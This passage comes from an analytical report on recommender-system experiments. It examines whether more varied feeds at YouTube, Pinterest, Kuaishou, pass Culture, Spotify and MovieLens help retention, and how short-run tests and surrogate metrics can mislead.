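Studies of variety have no exact counterpart to limits on advertisements, but reverse causation is possible there too, because people who visit more often come across more topics. The Spotify and Japanese news studies adjusted for some differences between users, but the Pandora results show that such adjustments can move an estimate further from the truth, and that nobody can tell from the observational data alone whether this has happened.

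Platforms face the same difficulty when they decide how much a click or a comment should count in ranking. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarised a workshop of 18 specialists, many from large platforms, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They explain that estimates from users' ordinary behaviour are precise but biased, while estimates from experiments require many large, long tests.

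### Early effects that grow, shrink or were never there

Randomised tests avoid confounding, but a short one measures only the early effect. In the Pandora experiment, the effect of advertisements kept growing for about a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. Increasing advertisements by 1% reduced listening by about 0.02% in the early months and 0.07% by the end. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023), in *Personalized Versioning*, studied later Pandora experiments on more than seven million users and again found that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise.

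Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora less often. People listening on fewer days accounted for 42% of the decline, and people who did not listen at all in the final month accounted for 40%. The other 18% came from shorter listening on the days people did use Pandora. A test that measured only time per visit would have missed most of the decline.

Retention tends to change slowly because people use a service out of habit and only occasionally reconsider. Where customers pay monthly, a one-week test ends before most of them have had a chance to cancel. Running a test for longer doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise, either. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports this for sessions per user at Microsoft. Over time, the gap between frequent and infrequent visitors widens, which cancels out the benefit of more data.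 Detecting a small effect on return visits therefore requires more users.

Some effects fade instead of growing. A novelty effect occurs when people try something because it is new and then lose interest. Microsoft saw one when it made the link to its Hotmail email service on the MSN home page open in a separate window. People clicked the link several more times, probably out of surprise. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which people do worse with a new design until they get used to it. A more varied feed could produce either. People might tap on unfamiliar items out of curiosity for a few days, or ignore them until they found some they liked.

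Kohavi and colleagues warn that most apparent effects of this kind are noise. On the first day of a 21-day test, the estimate rests on about one twenty-first of the final data, so it is about 4.6 times as uncertain. Even if the change does nothing, there is a 67% chance that the first day's result will fall outside the range expected for the final one. If the estimate starts well below zero, it will usually drift back up as data accumulate, which looks like users warming to the change. In one of their examples, a metric began negative and rose steadily for four days, even though both groups had the same version of the site. A team that expects variety to help later could easily mistake this drift for confirmation.

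### Predicting the long run from the short run

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to multiply the short-run effect by a conversion factor:

Δ*R* = *β*Δ*S* + *δ*

Here Δ*S* is the change in a short-run measure such as clicks, *β* is how much retention rises for each extra unit of that measure, and *δ* is the tested change's effect on retention by other routes. The company can measure Δ*S* in a week. To predict Δ*R*, it has to know *β* and assume *δ* is zero.

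Suppose that each 1% increase in clicks causes retention to rise by 0.2 percentage points, and that a more varied feed reduces clicks by 2%. Using clicks as a surrogate for retention, we would predict a loss of 0.4 points. If the varied feed also makes people less bored over the following months, and this adds 0.6 points, retention will actually rise by 0.2 points. If it adds only 0.1 points, retention will fall by 0.3 points, and the prediction will have the right direction. The week's clicks are the same in both cases. Statisticians call the first case, where the surrogate gives the wrong direction, the surrogate paradox.

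The estimate of *β* can also be wrong. If a company derives it from correlations between users, confounders such as free time will distort it. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, but many companies have run too few long ones. The participants also warned that teams might game the measure. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could send everyone a weekly notification, which would raise activity on day 7 but do little for activity on day 60.

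A company can check how well a surrogate would have performed in past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared a new combined measure with its existing one on 123 old A/B tests of changes such as better recommendations. The new measure did better, and Netflix adopted it. The workshop participants found that the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the same outcome, was often hard to beat. In tests of variety, short-run retention has an advantage over clicks because it begins to rise as soon as people start returning more often.

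### How a harmful change can look good

Even a perfect measurement of this month's churn can mislead. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of a service that people constantly join and leave.

Each user in the model belongs to a group that the recommender serves well or badly, and is also either patient or impatient, which the recommender cannot see. Recommendation quality is 0.75 for the well-served group and 0.25 for the badly served one. Patience is 0.75 or 0.25. The chance that someone leaves in a given month is

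(1 − quality) × (1 − patience)

so a patient, well-served user has a 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% chance of leaving. Suppose that 100,000 people join each month, 25,000 of each type. The number of patient, well-served users will settle at 400,000, because 6.25% of 400,000 is 25,000 and departures then match arrivals.

The company then introduces an algorithm that raises quality from 0.25 to about 0.44 for the badly served group and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for the well-served group.

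| Type of user | Monthly churn, old | Monthly churn, new | Users, old | Users in the long run, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well served, patient | 6.3% | 7.4% | 400,000 | 337,000 |
| Well served, impatient | 18.8% | 22.3% | 133,000 | 112,000 |
| Badly served, patient | 18.8% | 14.1% | 133,000 | 178,000 |
| Badly served, impatient | 56.3% | 42.2% | 44,000 | 59,000 |
| Total | | | 711,000 | 686,000 |

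In the first month, about 96,900 people leave instead of 100,000, so a one-month test would show that the new algorithm reduces churn. The total number of users rises to 715,000 after two months. It then declines, dropping below its original level in the seventh month and eventually settling 3.5% lower. The badly served group turns over quickly, so the gains there arrive early. The well-served group contains many people who would have stayed for more than a year, so the slightly higher monthly losses there take a long time to add up.

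The same arithmetic can make a good change look bad. If quality for the well-served group rose from 0.75 to 0.78 while quality for the badly served group fell from 0.25 to 0.10, about 104,000 people would leave in the first month, but the service would eventually grow to 754,000. Variety could in principle have this effect if a varied feed slightly pleased broad listeners, who tend to stay, and annoyed narrow listeners, who tend to leave soon anyway. Retention would then fall at first and rise later, even if nobody's tastes changed.

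Ma did not test the model on data from a real service, and the model assumes that people who leave never come back. The misleading result also occurs only if the proportional gain for the badly served group is more than nine times the proportional loss for the well-served group. In the example above, it is twelve times. A company could often spot the problem by looking at the groups separately. In the example, the number of well-served people who leave in the first month rises from 50,000 to about 59,400.

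### How often the direction reverses

The model shows that a sign reversal is possible, but actual experiments suggest that it is uncommon. Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought that long-run effects usually have the same sign as short-run ones, though the size often changes.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, each tested for at least 63 days. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the 63-day result. About 95% of the time, the predicted and actual results led to the same conclusion about whether a version was significantly better than the existing one, significantly worse, or neither. The 14-day data never led them to favour a version that was significantly harmful over 63 days.

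This is reassuring, but less so for variety than it first appears. Roughly four in five versions showed no significant effect after 63 days, so much of the agreement consists of finding nothing twice. Among versions that did turn out significantly better, the two-week prediction identified only 65%. The other 35% are where benefits that take time to appear would be. (The paper's other figures suggest that agreement may have been slightly lower. About 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, which would allow at most 92.5% exact agreement.)

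The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, including the 14 used for the prediction. If a version raised the measure by 1% for six weeks and then lowered it by 1% for three weeks, the average effect would still be positive, and the study would not detect the reversal. Pandora's effects were still growing long after 63 days.

The other evidence comes from Microsoft, where Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which novelty or primacy effects turned a statistically significant result in one direction into a significant result in the other. However, they advised teams to abandon changes that were significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Supporters of variety predict changes that start badly and end well, but a company that follows this advice will rarely see one because it will have stopped the test.

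Long tests of chronological feeds also suggest that short-run engagement is a reasonable guide to retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on these feeds for months or years instead of ranking posts by predicted engagement. Those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to stay, and the gap persisted. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore seems to retain users better than chronological order. But the platforms' normal ranking also used other signals, such as measures of quality, which may explain some of the difference.

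The workshop participants thought that published work overstates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting to read about. Suppose a company runs 200 long tests and finds four reversals. If it publishes all four, along with four of the 196 ordinary results, readers will see reversals in half of the published tests when the true rate is 2%. The participants' view is a judgement that nobody has checked with a count, and they acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

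Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so even a 1% reversal rate would mean at least 100 reversals a year at each of them. For variety, it matters most whether increasing it belongs to a class of changes that tend to reverse.

### Reversals involving quality and relevance

The participants identified a few such classes, including aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave, and certain pricing experiments. The class closest to recommendation involves the quality or relevance of what people see.

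| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users | Higher activity on most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Lower activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of the holdout after three months |

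In each case, a test of two or three weeks would have favoured the version that did worse later. In Facebook's ranking experiment, most of the effect came from removing penalties on clickbait and pages built mainly to show advertisements.

The evidence for these cases is weaker than for the Twitter and Pandora experiments. The one-month Facebook result comes from an internal company document, the two-year result from a 2023 book, and the YouTube result from an account by someone at the company in a 2017 book. None has a published confidence interval. They are also the sort of striking result that the participants thought gets reported too often.

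Early and late effects can also conflict in a search engine. Kohavi and colleagues also describe a Bing experiment in which a bug, rather than a deliberate change, gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30% because the advertisements looked more useful by comparison. The researchers expected these users to switch to a competitor eventually, but did not measure this.

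None of these changes was designed to alter variety. The platforms measure quality item by item, for example by whether a headline is clickbait, and an item's quality is the same whoever sees it. Variety depends on the whole slate, so a slate can score well on one and badly on the other. Ten excellent cake recipes, for example, would have high quality but little variety.

The usual explanation for the quality reversals also does not apply directly to variety. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who then feel cheated, and after enough disappointments they may use the service less. Someone shown a third good cake recipe may be bored but has not been cheated. Boredom might also build up and reduce use, but the Facebook and YouTube results are not evidence that it does. YouTube and Pinterest have tested variety itself over longer periods.

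## Experiments in which a more varied feed brought people back

YouTube has published two sets of tests in which changing the mix of videos on its home page increased the number of daily users. Where it gives a figure, the gain is about 0.05%, or one more user for every two thousand, and it reports no initial drop in engagement in either set. Only Pinterest describes a repetitive feed doing better at first and worse later, and little detail about its evidence is public.

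### Fewer near-duplicates on YouTube's home page

Recommenders often fill a page with very similar items, and engineers usually limit this with hand-written rules, such as a cap on the number of videos from one channel. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) considered such rules a poor model of how much variety people want. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, they used a determinantal point process instead. Pinterest adopted the same kind of model in 2021.

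In the model's plain form, two cooking videos with a quality of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.9 get a joint score of 0.9² × 0.9² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.12. Replacing one of them with a travel video that has a quality of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the score to 0.9² × 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.29, even though the travel video's quality is a third lower.

Wilhelm and colleagues report substantial increases in engagement in both the short and the long run. Sigerson and colleagues add that the test ran for more than four months and that it raised the number of people who watched at least one video a day, an effect that grew over the course of the test. They don't say how large the effect was.

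Daily use responds slowly, so a growing effect is not surprising. At the pace the workshop participants gave for social media, a four-month test would have captured about 94% of the eventual gain. Sigerson and colleagues cite the test as an example of an effect whose size, but not direction, changes after a typical test ends. The test supports the claim that variety brings people back later, but not the claim that it reduces engagement in the short term.

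### Spreading the page over a person's likely intents

Two videos can look quite different and still serve the same purpose. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, therefore tried to cover the different things a visitor might have come to YouTube for, which they call intents. Their algorithm adds a last step to the existing re-ranker. It fills the page from the top, and at each position it picks the video *j* with the highest value of

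*s*ⱼ × (Σ P(*v*) Q(*j* | *v*))^γ

Here *s*ⱼ is the quality score from the earlier stages, P(*v*) is the probability that the visitor has intent *v*, and Q(*j* | *v*) is the chance that she enjoys the video if she has that intent. The sum runs over all intents. The exponent γ controls how much the intents matter, and at zero the algorithm ignores them.

After placing a video, the algorithm lowers the probability it assigns to the intent that the video serves. In Wang and colleagues' example, a yoga video is in first place. The second video matters only if the visitor skips the first, so the algorithm chooses the second as if she had. Skipping a yoga video makes it less likely that she wants yoga, but doesn't rule it out, because she may not have liked that one.

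Suppose there is a 60% chance that she wants yoga and a 40% chance that she wants cooking, and that she enjoys half of the videos that match what she wants and none of the others. She would pass over the yoga video half the time if she wanted yoga and every time if she wanted cooking, so the overall chance that she passes over it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If she does pass over it, the chance that she wants yoga falls from 60% to (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 43%, and cooking becomes more likely, at 57%.

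(This is the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. The formulas printed in the paper do not produce the drop. One of them sets the chance of enjoying a video, given a matching intent, equal to the overall chance of enjoying it, and the two terms then cancel in the updating formula, which leaves the belief in yoga at 60%. The yoga example and the live results both suggest that YouTube's system does lower the belief.)

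This favours cooking only slightly. YouTube set γ to 0.02, and (0.57 / 0.43)^0.02 is about 1.006, so a cooking video would take second place only if the best remaining yoga video's quality score was less than 0.6% higher. The advantage for cooking grows to 2.0% after two yoga videos in a row and 3.4% after three. With these numbers, the algorithm mostly decides between videos with nearly equal scores and only gradually overrides the ranking.

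### What YouTube changed, and what happened

The main test used two intents, exploration and familiarity, instead of topics such as yoga and cooking. Exploration meant that a person wanted a channel she had never watched, and familiarity meant that she preferred one she knew. A model predicted the probability of each intent from recent behaviour, and YouTube retrained it every six hours. Given one page on which someone watched a new channel and one on which someone didn't, the model would rank the first higher about 73% of the time.

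People were more likely to explore late in a long session, perhaps because they had caught up with their usual channels. People who tended to abandon videos early also explored more. Each person's willingness to explore changed a good deal over the day, but their daily average stayed fairly steady, which fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that breadth of listening is a stable trait among Spotify users.

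YouTube compared the algorithm with its existing system over what it considers a long period. Wang and colleagues also tested interest in a particular creator and preference for long or short videos as two other kinds of intent.

| Intents | Daily active users | User enjoyment | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or familiar channels | +0.05% | +0.09% | More topics watched per user, with the gain growing over time |
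| Particular creators | +0.05% | not given | Viewing of new creators +0.56%, pairs of users and topics +0.13% |
| Long or short videos | not given | +0.06% | Home-page viewing +0.59% |

YouTube calculates user enjoyment from time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality, but does not disclose the formula. In the main test, home-page viewing and the number of satisfied users both rose relative to the control group as the weeks passed. People also returned to channels they had discovered during the test, which suggests that they liked what they found and were not just clicking on anything unfamiliar.

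Wang and colleagues left out the length of the test, the number of users and all absolute values. They removed the time axis from their charts, which show that the gains grew but not whether this took weeks or months.

It is also unclear how much of the DAU gain came from variety. The algorithm showed more new channels to people who seemed to want them at the time and fewer to people who did not. On pages at around the 80th percentile of predicted exploration, people saw about as many videos from new channels as the control group did but watched 4% more of them, which reflects better targeting. The control group had no intent model, so the test combined a new way of predicting what people want with a new way of diversifying the page, and the gain could have come from either.

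The control group's home page was also diversified, with methods similar to those of Wilhelm and colleagues. The 0.05% is the effect of diversifying further or differently, and we can infer little from it about how much worse a page with no diversification would do.

Another experiment varied γ between 0.005 and 0.04. As γ rose, the number of topics people watched and their viewing of new creators rose steadily, while the average predicted relevance of the recommendations fell steadily. DAU rose and then fell, peaking near 0.02. A team that chose γ by predicted relevance alone or topics watched alone would have picked one end of the range and missed the setting that brought the most people back.

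The falling relevance score is the closest these tests come to showing a short-run downside of variety, but it is a model's prediction, not a measure of what viewers did.

If the 0.05% comes from the same runs used to choose 0.02 as the best setting, it is probably a little too high, because the best result among several settings is likely to be partly due to chance.

### Why a gain of 0.05% matters

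Wang and colleagues say that YouTube serves billions of users daily. For every billion, a 0.05% increase is 500,000 more people a day. They add that the number of daily active users on large platforms has reached saturation, so that few changes move it detectably.

Detecting such a gain takes a very large test. Suppose half of all users are active on a given day, so that a 0.05% gain raises the share to 50.025%. A company would need about 63 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this in a single day. Averaging over many days and adjusting for each person's past activity reduces the number, but most services still could not run a test that large.

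Twitter's experiment on structural diversity detected no change in retention, but its confidence interval extended more than five percent of the average on either side of its midpoint. That margin is over a hundred times YouTube's effect, so the two results are compatible. A smaller service that varies its feed and sees no change in retention can conclude that the effect isn't large, but not that variety doesn't work.

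Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, has reported a gain of about the same size. Its recommendation system is trained only on data from videos it chose to show, so people's interest in anything it rarely shows goes unrecorded. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a method of the same name meant to correct this bias. The team tested it on 10% of traffic, after a week in which both groups received the same version to check that they were comparable.

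In Kuaishou's test of the correction, daily active users (DAU) rose by 0.069% (interval 0.01% to 0.13%) and a measure of diversity rose by 0.097% (0.01% to 0.18%). Completed plays and watch time rose or showed no clear change. The YouTube figures come without intervals, and these show how close to zero the true effect could be even after a large test. The Kuaishou engineers think that people returned because the feed uncovered more of their interests. But the correction raised both variety and DAU, and it may also have made the recommendations more accurate.

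### Six variety tests in a short-video feed

The widest comparison of methods comes from a short-video platform with over 100 million daily active users, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, do not name. They tried three approaches, each at two stages of the recommender:

- The exploration methods showed people some categories outside their recent viewing. At the retrieval stage, the system kept a tally of good and bad reactions to each category and favoured the promising ones, with some randomness so that uncertain categories also got a chance. At the later ranking stage, it sometimes (with a probability of 25%) demoted a category the person had watched a lot, and sometimes (15%) promoted a new one that a model thought the person might like.
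- The debiasing method divided each video's predicted score by the average for its category. Some categories get much higher scores than others from almost everyone, so a plain ranking fills up with them. A video with a predicted 45% chance of a long view, in a category where 45% is normal, scores 1.0. A video with a predicted 25% chance, in a category where 19% is normal, scores 1.3 and ranks above it.
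- The sliding-window method looked at ten consecutive videos at a time and rewarded sequences whose videos differed from one another. It worked on the ranked list of videos and again at the re-ranking stage.

Each test covered 10% or 20% of the platform's traffic and lasted 3 to 13 days. Together, the tests involved more than ten million people. The table gives percentage changes relative to the comparison group. A long view lasts at least 18 seconds, or to the end of a shorter video. Repetition measures how many of the videos in a short stretch share a broad category, so a negative change means more variety. Coverage is the number of narrower categories a person saw during the whole test.

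| Method and stage | Likes | Comments | Long views | Repetition | Coverage | Time per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, retrieval | −0.154 | −0.001 | +0.024 | −1.091 | +1.272 | −0.026 |
| Exploration, ranking | −0.007 | +0.173 | +0.059 | −1.610 | +0.765 | −0.017 |
| Debiasing, early ranking | −1.072 | −1.299 | +0.082 | −0.861 | +2.759 | +0.100 |
| Debiasing, late ranking | +0.423 | −0.429 | +0.175 | −3.338 | +3.360 | +0.141 |
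| Sliding window, late ranking | +0.732 | −0.819 | +0.917 | −4.645 | −0.181 | +0.016 |
| Sliding window, re-ranking | +0.423 | −0.255 | −0.219 | −2.309 | −0.059 | +0.077 |

All six versions made short stretches of the feed less repetitive, and none clearly did worse overall. Comments fell in five of the six tests and likes in three, while long views rose in five and time per user in four. Time per user changed by at most 0.141%. Li and colleagues report a 1.167% gain in total time at one point in their text, but 0.167% in their table. They do not give confidence intervals for these results, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

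The sliding-window method reduced repetition the most, yet people saw slightly fewer categories over the whole test. It seems to have spaced out the same categories better without adding new ones. Debiasing both spaced out categories and added new ones, and it also had the largest gains in time spent. When debiasing ran late in the ranking, the number of broad categories that people watched or reacted to rose by 0.414%, much less than the 3.360% rise in what they were shown. The two figures use different levels of category, so they are not strictly comparable.

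Li and colleagues did not report retention. They mention in their conclusion that new users' long-term engagement grew together with diversity, but the paper contains no data on this. A retention effect would have been hard to detect in so short a test, even with a very good measure. At the pace given for social media, 3 days would show about 7% of the eventual effect and 13 days about 26%. An eventual gain of 0.05% in daily active users would therefore appear as 0.013% at most.

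The paper's results table offers weak evidence that the groups with varied feeds had more users. Total time did slightly better than time per user in every test, which implies between 0.015% and 0.061% more users in those groups. But with ten million people in each group, chance alone would commonly make the sizes differ by 0.045%. If the tests shared a comparison group that happened to be small, all six figures would be too high.

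The same researchers also studied one month of records from about 66,000 users, without changing what anyone saw. Among stretches of ten videos with similar predicted relevance, people watched for longer when the stretch covered more categories, up to a point. Beyond that, very high variety sometimes went with shorter viewing. This resembles the peak in YouTube's DAU, though in this study people's own habits partly determined what they were shown.

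### An early benefit from repetition at Pinterest

According to the trade publication Social Media Today, Pinterest's engineers wrote in an April 2026 post on the re-ranker that showing people content similar to what they have already searched for can raise engagement in the short term, but that these signals quickly turn negative. A team that tested a more repetitive feed for a few days would therefore be tempted to launch it.

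The engineers expect visually repetitive content to shorten people's visits and make them less likely to return. They also think it makes the system's data worse. If a feed shows someone little except cake, her saves will mostly be of cake, and the next day's feed will be based on less information about what else she would like.

Pinterest responded by widening its definition of similarity. Product-type labels don't show whether two Pins look alike, so the company also compared their images, their text, and whether the same people tend to engage with both.

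Social Media Today's article gives no sample size, test length or effect size for the reversal, so "quickly" could mean a few days or several weeks, and the early benefit could be trivial or large. It is also unclear whether Pinterest measured a fall in retention, because its engineers say only that repetitive content is "likely to reduce" the chance that people return.

### The four cases together

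| | Change | Length | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2018 | Penalty for similar videos on the home page | More than 4 months | Engagement rose | More daily viewers, with a growing gain |
| YouTube, intents | Page spread over new and familiar channels | Long, but undisclosed | No loss reported | DAU +0.05%, enjoyment +0.09% |
| Short-video platform | Six versions of three variety methods | 3 to 13 days | Mixed: likes −1.07% to +0.73%, time per user −0.03% to +0.14% | Not measured |
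| Pinterest | Feed closer to what people had already searched for | Not given | Engagement rose | Engagement fell |

Pinterest's change made the feed more repetitive, while the changes in the other rows made it more varied. If Pinterest's result is reversed, its row is the only one in which variety hurts at first and helps later. It also has the least detail. The YouTube rows have the best evidence on retention, and in them variety helped from the start, or at least did no reported harm.

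This result is more convenient for a platform than the one Pinterest describes. If variety improves engagement in the first weeks, a company doesn't need a year-long holdout to discover it, and ordinary tests will lead it to change the feed in the right direction. The company may still add too little variety, since a short test shows only part of the gain in daily use. Finding the right amount is harder than finding out that some variety helps, and YouTube's experiment with γ suggests that the best amount is well below the maximum.

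### Which tests companies publish

Six of the seven people who wrote the paper on intents worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and one of them, Ed Chi, also worked on the 2018 paper. Pinterest engineers wrote the Pinterest account. Li and colleagues list only university affiliations, but they needed the platform's cooperation to run their tests. No outsider can rerun any of these experiments or examine the data. Wang and colleagues cite "business compliance reasons" for omitting the length of the tests and the absolute figures.

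Published results can look better than typical ones without anyone having done anything wrong, because companies try many versions of an idea, launch the ones that work and tend to write papers about what they launched. YouTube alone has tried methods for adding variety that range from simple rules to trained models, and some of the published ones became part of the baseline for later tests.

Publishing only significant results can greatly exaggerate the gains when the true gains are small. Suppose a company tests 20 variety methods, each of which truly raises DAU by 0.02%, and each test has a standard error of 0.025 percentage points. A result has to exceed about 0.049% to be statistically significant. Two or three of the tests will probably do so, and their average estimate will be about 0.06%. If the company publishes only those, readers will think variety is three times as effective as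 it is.

The YouTube gains are unlikely to be pure luck. The intent algorithm raised daily active users with two separate sets of intents, and Kuaishou found a gain of similar size with a different method. YouTube's 2018 effect also grew over four months, whereas lucky early results usually shrink. More likely, the gains are real but somewhat smaller than published.

Reversals are more likely to be published because they are surprising. A lasting loss of clicks from more variety is neither surprising nor good publicity, so teams have less reason to publish it. Published experiments therefore probably include too many gains and reversals and too few plain losses.

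Li and colleagues partly avoid the problem by reporting all six versions, including the ones that lost likes and comments. Their results are also the least impressive. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) is another sign that gains are not typical. Several of the researchers work at pass Culture, a French service that recommends cultural activities. They describe adding variety without harming core business metrics as still "a significant industry challenge", seven years after YouTube reported doing so with the same family of models.

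## Experiments in which variety cost engagement or made no difference

The clearest published loss in engagement comes from pass Culture, where two more varied versions of the home page cut the click rate by more than a third. Tests at Pinterest that widened the range of skin tones in fashion results mostly did not change engagement, and a small experiment on a film site had mixed results. Most of these tests could not have detected a change in retention as small as YouTube's 0.05%, so they are much better evidence about clicks and saves than about retention.

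### Fewer clicks on a French culture app

The French government launched pass Culture in 2019 to encourage people aged 15 to 20 to take part in cultural activities. It gives each user a fixed credit to spend on things like books, cinema tickets and opera. Bookings are concentrated on books and cinema, while museums and live performance struggle to attract new audiences. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to use the app's home page to widen the range of bookings.

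The test ran for ten days on about 400,000 users in three groups. For every user, a retrieval model chose 1,000 candidates, and the home page showed up to 60 of them, most popular first. In two of the groups, a determinantal point process picked the 60. One version weighed how different the items were against how well each one matched the user, while the other selected only for dissimilar titles and descriptions.

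The researchers scored each recommendation by how new it was to the person, based on their past activity. A new category earned 2.5 points, a new type of venue earned 2, and smaller novelties earned up to 2 more points.

| Version of the home page | Click rate | Average novelty score (maximum 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Varied, matched to the person | 0.34% | 3.51 |
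| Varied, not matched to the person | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The varied versions raised novelty by 12% and 15% and reduced the click rate by 37% and 46%. In an earlier offline trial on 10,000 users, they had reduced the average similarity between users and recommendations by only 24% and 27%. A re-ranker that scores items one at a time can overstate the loss from variety, as in the example of the three cake recipes, but here the loss online was larger than the offline trial suggested. The comparison is loose, because the offline trial measured similarity rather than clicks and mostly covered active users.

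The last step, from the matched version to the unmatched one, looks like a poor tradeoff, since it increased novelty by 2% and reduced clicks by another 14%.

The varied pages may not even have introduced people to more new things. If the items people clicked were, on average, as new to them as the items they saw, the clicks per thousand showings would add up to 16.9 novelty points on the existing page, but only 11.9 and 10.4 on the varied ones. The varied pages could still have done better if people clicked mainly on the unfamiliar items, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't report what people clicked on or booked.

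Some of the loss may also have come from showing less popular items first. If the existing recommender sorted all 1,000 candidates by popularity, its page would have started with the most popular of them. The varied versions could sort only the 60 items that the point process had already chosen.

The experiment did not measure whether people came back, and it would have been a weak test of that. If half of all users normally returned within some period, then with about 130,000 people per group it could reliably have detected only a relative change of about 1% or more in that share. If habits change as slowly as they do on social media, ten days would show a fifth of the eventual effect, so the eventual change in retention would have had to exceed 5% to be reliably detected.

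### Podcasts on Spotify

In their podcast test, Holtz and colleagues found that personalised suggestions raised streams by 28.90% but made each person's listening less varied, which they call an engagement-diversity trade-off.

Spotify randomised personalisation, though, not variety. The personalised shelf could have attracted more plays because it matched people's tastes better, with narrower listening as a side effect. The test doesn't show how engagement would change if a re-ranker replaced, say, the ninth-best personal suggestion with something less similar to the other eight. The paper also reports how varied people's plays were, but not how varied the shelves were.

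Two further results suggest that the shelf had limited reach. It raised the share of users who tried any podcast from 4.8% to 6.5%, but people who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts than they would have with the popular shelf. The narrowing also occurred mostly where Spotify had placed the recommendations. Entropy was 17.70% lower for streams that began on the home screen and 3.31% lower for streams that began elsewhere in the app, such as search.

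Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until 17 July 2019, about eleven weeks after the test ended. The two groups' differences in streams, entropy and variety between listeners shrank quickly, and some disappeared. They concluded that a company can correct course if personalisation turns out to narrow people's listening.

The later part of this follow-up is hard to interpret. Spotify briefly took the shelf down after the test, then relaunched the personalised version for everyone in late May. From then on, both groups had the personalised shelf, so they would have converged even if the effects of personalisation were lasting. The first weeks of May, when neither group had the shelf, are better evidence that the effects faded.

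The study did not measure retention. The researchers note that narrower listening could increase churn if the correlation that Anderson and colleagues found is causal, but their own data cannot test this. Even comparing cancellations would have had little chance of detecting such an effect. If 2% of subscribers cancelled each month, the smallest change that groups of this size could reliably detect would be about 0.085 percentage points. Narrower podcast listening could affect only the 4.8% of users who would have listened to podcasts under either version, and their cancellation rate would have had to rise from 2% to about 3.8% to change the overall rate by that much.

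Other experiments have randomised personalisation, with inconsistent effects on variety. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment in online news, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), in which personalisation narrowed individuals' reading, even in parts of the site that the algorithm did not control. They also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) in which a recommender left individuals' variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across all users. *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, a study of Pinterest, cites an experiment on Alibaba in which removing personalisation reduced both engagement and sales. People evidently respond to recommendations that suit them, but a platform can add variety without giving up personalisation.

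### A film site with two kinds of user

Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) began *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* by interviewing 17 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films based on its users' ratings. Of the 16 who discussed whether the site's suggestions were too narrow, 12 had felt at some point that they were. Most did not mind, and six of the ten who expressed a clear attitude were neutral, saying that narrow or broad recommendations could each be useful, depending on the situation.

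The researchers then ran an experiment on 1,859 active users for six weeks from November 2022. They divided people into generalists and specialists according to how varied their past ratings were, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the site:

- The control group kept the usual home page.
- The carousel group also got a row of broad recommendations at the top. The researchers had sorted all the films into 24 clusters, and each page of broad recommendations contained one film from every cluster.
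- The slider group got the same row with a control for choosing among five levels of variety. It started at the middle level, which drew on 15 clusters.

All three groups saw a notice that their recommendations might change, so the notice could not explain a difference between groups. The control group's recommendations stayed the same. After the test, the researchers removed the new features and followed everyone for three more months. An asterisk in the table marks a difference from the control group that is significant at the 5% level.

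| | Control | Carousel | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists: logins per month, during test | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3* |
| Specialists: logins per month, afterwards | 4.3 | 5.7* | 6.2* |
| Generalists: logins per month, during test | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| Generalists: logins per month, afterwards | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Generalists: films rated, during test | 9.2 | 13.4* | 12.7 |
| Generalists: films saved per login, during test | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.69* |
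| Generalists: films saved per login, afterwards | 0.88 | 0.52* | 0.81 |

Specialists with either new feature logged in more often, and the difference lasted after the features were removed. Those who had used the carousel also spent more time on the site in the following three months, 106 minutes in total compared with 69 for the control group. Generalists did not log in significantly more often. They rated more films with the carousel but saved fewer to their wishlists, which suggests the broader recommendations included fewer films they wanted to watch.

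The researchers expected the slider to lead generalists to rate the most films because it was interactive, but the plain carousel did slightly better. In a survey after the test, people were less satisfied with the slider than with the carousel. The researchers inferred that users would rather receive a varied selection than adjust one themselves. Users moved the slider less than once each on average.

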